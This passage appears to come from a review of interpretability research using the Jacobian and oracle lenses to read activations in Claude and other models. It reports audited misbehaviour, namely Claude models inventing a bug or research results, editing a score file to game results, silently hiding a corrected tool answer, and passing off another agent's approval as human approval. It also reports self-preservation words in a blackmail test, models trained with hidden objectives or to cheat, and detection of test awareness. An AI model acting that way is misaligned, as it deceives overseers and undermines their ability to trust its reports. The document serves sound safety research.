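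The oracle lens removes that last restriction. Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to turn any phrase into an approximate template vector. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to take an activation and output phrases whose vectors add up to it as closely as possible. In tests on Haiku 4.5, the phrases' vectors explained an average of 31 percent of the variance in activations that had been rescaled to vary equally in all directions. This figure isn't comparable with the J-space's 10 percent, which uses the original scale and subtracts the variance that random vectors explain.

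Unlike a list of single words, phrases can show how concepts fit together. For a piece of faulty code, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. At most positions its phrases resembled likely continuations of the text, but at periods, line breaks and similar boundaries they were often comments on the situation. The oracle's reward depended only on reconstruction, so Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the activations themselves differ at these positions.

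A fluent phrase also contains more claims than a single word, and each could be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues expect fewer made-up details from the oracle than from similar systems that train the two models together, because here the first model is fixed and can't adapt to made-up descriptions. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a phrase is true. If an activation contains "delete", "keys" and "loop" separately, a sentence that relates them wrongly might reconstruct it just as well as an accurate one.

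## What has the method found when used to examine models?

A model can recognize that it is being tested, or notice its own mistake, without mentioning either in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes audits that looked for such assessments in Claude models. In most audits, researchers read the Jacobian lens's word lists by hand. Some audits also used an intervention or a comparison model, while others relied only on the lens's readouts.

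### A blackmail test

In a scenario from earlier safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens before the model had written anything. At the emails about the affair, the readout included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, it included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the reply, it included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

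These words don't show that Sonnet was considering blackmail. The emails describe a man with a secret, so a reader who only recognized the plot would also think of "leverage". "Murder" looks more like an association with the genre than something an email assistant would consider doing.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To test whether they affected the model's behavior, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens with similar meanings from the readouts and ablated their lens vectors at every position in the workspace layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation:

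| | Normal | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had no effect, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000. In most ablated runs, Sonnet still refused because blackmail is wrong, so recognizing the test was at most one of several reasons for its good behavior.

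Nanda argues that the ablation could have changed the model's behavior by changing its written reasoning, even if it did not affect any unstated belief. Removing these directions makes the model less likely to write words like "test", and a model that has written "this is clearly a test" will take that sentence into account when it acts. Nanda suspects that banning the words from the output would also have greatly reduced the 71 percent.

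Nanda still expects some real effect, because Sonnet never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 normal runs where it didn't mention a test. If the true rate of blackmail in those runs had been the 7 percent seen under ablation, the chance of no attempts would have been about 2 percent. However, these runs may have differed from the others in ways that made blackmail less likely. Banning the words while leaving the activations alone would be a better test. Ablating 28 unrelated lens vectors would show how much of the change came from general disruption to the model.

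### Explaining odd behavior

Another case involved a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or search result to manipulate a model. An auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and Opus chose interpretability research. The agent returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. As Opus processed the invented results, the readout contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether Opus had seen the results, "honest" and "transparency" appeared in the readout.

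Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Opus left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript, and he considers the case strong evidence that the lens can help researchers form hypotheses. But without an intervention, we don't know that this is why Opus left the results out. The explanation also wouldn't account for why Opus made up other results.

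Four more cases came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What Opus 4.6 did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one without saying so | "hiding", then "secret" |
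| Had another agent approve an action and presented this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before Opus had written any word related to deception. In the third, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer, so it can't have been a reaction to the error. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the appearance of "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An automatic monitor that searched for "hiding" would have raised an alarm even if Opus had later reported the discrepancy. Nanda expects many false positives from this kind of monitoring and does not consider these four cases strong evidence that the lens is useful in practice.

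### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can check a readout more directly when they know what a model has learned to hide. Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. The model caters to these biases and hides that it does so.

Gurnee and colleagues studied a model with a hidden objective, checking whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of its answers. The words appeared for recipe requests, questions about the model itself and even "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

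Nanda is impressed because many researchers had taken a while to discover this objective. But narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, so the lens might not reveal an ordinary model's objectives as easily. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know this would have to notice those words in lists made up mostly of words like "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

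The paper's introduction describes a second model as disposed to write malicious code. More precisely, MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained it to cheat on coding tasks, and it then began to misbehave in other ways. They first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally gave it safety training that only partly corrected the behavior.

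Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to the original model and the versions from the three later stages. They forced each answer to begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the top ten at that token. There were almost none for the original model and many for all three later versions. For example, these words appeared when a user asked for a program to validate credit card numbers, even though that request involved no test to cheat on.

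The words were already common after the first stage, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. That makes them weaker evidence of deceptive intent, because documents about cheating could have led the model to associate such words with any coding task. But the words became more common after reinforcement learning and less common after safety training, as we would expect if they tracked the behavior. Nanda is less impressed by this result than by the previous one because he suspects that such misalignment has a prominent direction that is easy to detect.

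### How often is a readout misleading?

Overall, Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. It would work best early in an investigation, when a suspicious word is some evidence but not proof. Nanda also called for more data on its reliability and false positives.

Gurnee and colleagues provide some data on whether the lens can detect that a model recognizes it is being tested. Their score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM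 Activations*).

An automated system using these descriptions checked about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 and flagged 198 where the model seemed to believe it was in a test but didn't say so. The lens score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853, meaning that a random flagged position scored higher than a random unflagged one about 85 percent of the time (chance would be 50 percent).

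Because flagged positions are so rare, a detector with this accuracy would still raise mostly false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7 percent of the others, or more than 6,000 positions. That is about 65 for every flagged one. Some of these might be real cases that the other method missed, since neither method gives certain answers.

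Further checks suggest that the score measures something about recognizing tests. Steering the model towards treating a conversation as a test raised the score on all six sets of evaluations tested. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look more like real use lowered it on all 11 sets tested, significantly on eight. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude inside Anthropic. Opus may not have recognized the other six as tests, so their scores are not necessarily wrong.

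A commenter on Nanda's review tested whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B had followed a hint without saying so, and set the criteria for success beforehand. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set, so the lens was not clearly better than counting words.

The commenter also tested for false positives by removing the hints but keeping the labels from the versions with hints. A detector that responds only to hidden hint-following should then do no better than chance. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter called this chance, but if the score is an AUROC, chance is 0.5 and the whole interval is above it. The lens may have partly detected the kinds of question on which the model tends to follow hints.

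These figures all come from tests with a fixed target, so they don't measure how often an auditor would be misled when searching full word lists for anything suspicious.

### Auditing agents with three different tools

Large-scale audits increasingly rely on AI agents to read transcripts and use interpretability tools. Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens as a tool for such an agent. An Opus 4.6 agent received six transcripts and had to decide whether each of 18 claims about the model's internal state was true. It could query activations through the lens, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 10, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

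The agent with the lens did modestly better than the one with the sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one. It roughly matched the agent with the natural language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts, including a blackmail scenario and a rhyming couplet. It did much worse on the other two:

| Transcript | Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives an even number, which earns a reward, when the user asks for an odd one | 4.5 | 10.0 |
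| Model answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

On the first of these, one claim was about whether the model realized its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the agent called this evidence weak and ambiguous. A list of words was too vague to settle a claim about how ideas relate.

On the second, one claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The lens showed no Russian-related words there, so the agent judged the claim false. The lens may have missed the representation, but the claim could also be wrong. The answers came from the earlier study of natural language autoencoders, so an error by that method would count against the lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the autoencoders' training explicitly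 rewards faithful descriptions.

The lens had another disadvantage because the agent was instructed to trust ideas that appeared in several layers, but the tool returned only one layer, to match the other study. The agents also had to check claims that researchers had already written, so the comparison measured how well each tool confirms hypotheses more than how well it generates them. Nanda finds the result exciting because the lens is much easier to train than the alternatives and takes much less compute.

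The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release already used natural language autoencoders, and Nanda hopes that the Jacobian lens will appear in future Anthropic model cards, the reports that accompany new models. Interest in reading activations is growing partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more priority to monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words.

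### What training changes

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a finished Claude model with its base version, which had learned only to predict text. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the finished model's readout contained "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. The base model's readout contained "pain" and "feels" for both. The two versions of the prompt differed only in the dose, so the finished model must have assessed the dose before its turn to answer.

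Other comparisons suggested that the finished model monitors its own behavior. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the readout when the model played another character, but not when it spoke as Claude. When the researchers started its answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" became prominent. Yet in 88 percent of these cases, the model went on to argue for that option.

When Gurnee and colleagues told the finished model and the base model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept nearly always appeared in the readout. "Damn" also appeared in 82 percent of the finished model's trials and 30 percent of the base model's, but never when the instruction was to think about the concept. They haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction alone, makes "damn" appear, so the word may not be a sign of frustration at failing. Comparing failed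 trials with successful ones would help, but there were almost no successful ones.

Based on these findings, Gurnee and colleagues tried to change a model's behavior through training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. It then behaved better even when it wasn't interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readouts. Ablating the directions for these words removed most of the improvement. Nanda likes the experiment but notes that other theories of how models work could have predicted the same result.

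#### The assistant in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* uses the lens to interpret a direction found by other means. For each of 31 languages, the researchers took Qwen3-32B's average activation as an assistant and subtracted its average activation while playing other characters. Cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

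The lens suggested that the directions had a similar meaning. Decomposing each direction into lens vectors selected "recommendations" or "policies" first in 26 languages. The logit lens returned nothing interpretable in any language.

Ranking the whole vocabulary gave noisier results. "Assistance" was among the top ten words for 21 languages, but the German word "Erotische", which has no obvious connection to playing a character, was among the bottom ten for 28. For Chinese, the researchers point to "adherence" near the top as a sign that the assistant persona involves following rules. This evidence is weak because sexual terms in other languages ranked above it.

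### Neurons and autoencoders

Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Each neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and they used the Jacobian lens to read these vectors.

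One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little in common. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This figure may be too low if the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name.

The companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons as safety tools. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons using lens readouts, automated descriptions, and the passages that activated each neuron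 most, so the results don't show how much the lens contributed.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) used the averaged Jacobian without its word labels. They projected each activation onto the Jacobian's leading right singular vectors, keeping 1,536 of 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. They did this to stop the autoencoder from using its limited number of features on directions that barely affect the output.

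With the projection, simple classifiers limited to a few coordinates of the activation became more accurate on one benchmark at both layers tested. On a broader set of 113 datasets, they improved only slightly at one layer and did not improve at the other. When the researchers added an autoencoder, most of the gain over older autoencoders came from the new autoencoder's design, and the projection usually added little.

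The discarded directions also affected the model's predictions. Keeping only the projected activation preserved 92 to 95 percent of the model's performance, on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0. The new autoencoder preserved 97 to 99 percent when trained on full activations.

### Measuring uncertainty by pushing

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, used lens vectors to estimate whether a model's answer is wrong. Just before the answer, they read the last ten layers and found the token that most often ranked first. They then steered all ten layers along its lens vector $v_\ell$:

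$$h_\ell \to h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

An answer's robustness margin is the smallest size of $\alpha$ that changes the answer's meaning, found by increasing the size from 0.01 up to 0.50 in both directions. A small margin suggests uncertainty.

Across three open models and five sets of questions, correct answers had larger margins on average than wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the margin averaged 0.151 for correct answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. When used to detect wrong answers, the margin had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.75.

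A standard way to detect errors is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Adding the margin to this measure also raised the AUROC for all 15 pairs of model and dataset. But on trivia questions, the entropy of the model's token probabilities detected errors better than the margin did, and it requires no steering. On medical exam questions, adding the margin to entropy made detection slightly worse for all three models.

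Finding one margin can take up to 100 runs, so it needs to provide more information than a measure of confidence that takes less compute. It may partly measure ordinary confidence, since a shift in almost any direction can change an answer that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Repeating the test with random directions would show whether the lens vectors matter.

Komanduri and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on facts about selected people and things. Llama's average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 on questions it had newly learned to answer. Qwen2.5-7B's average margin rose by 0.018 on all questions about the selected subjects, but it also rose by 0.016 on questions about subjects left out of the training, so most of the increase seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from learning those facts.
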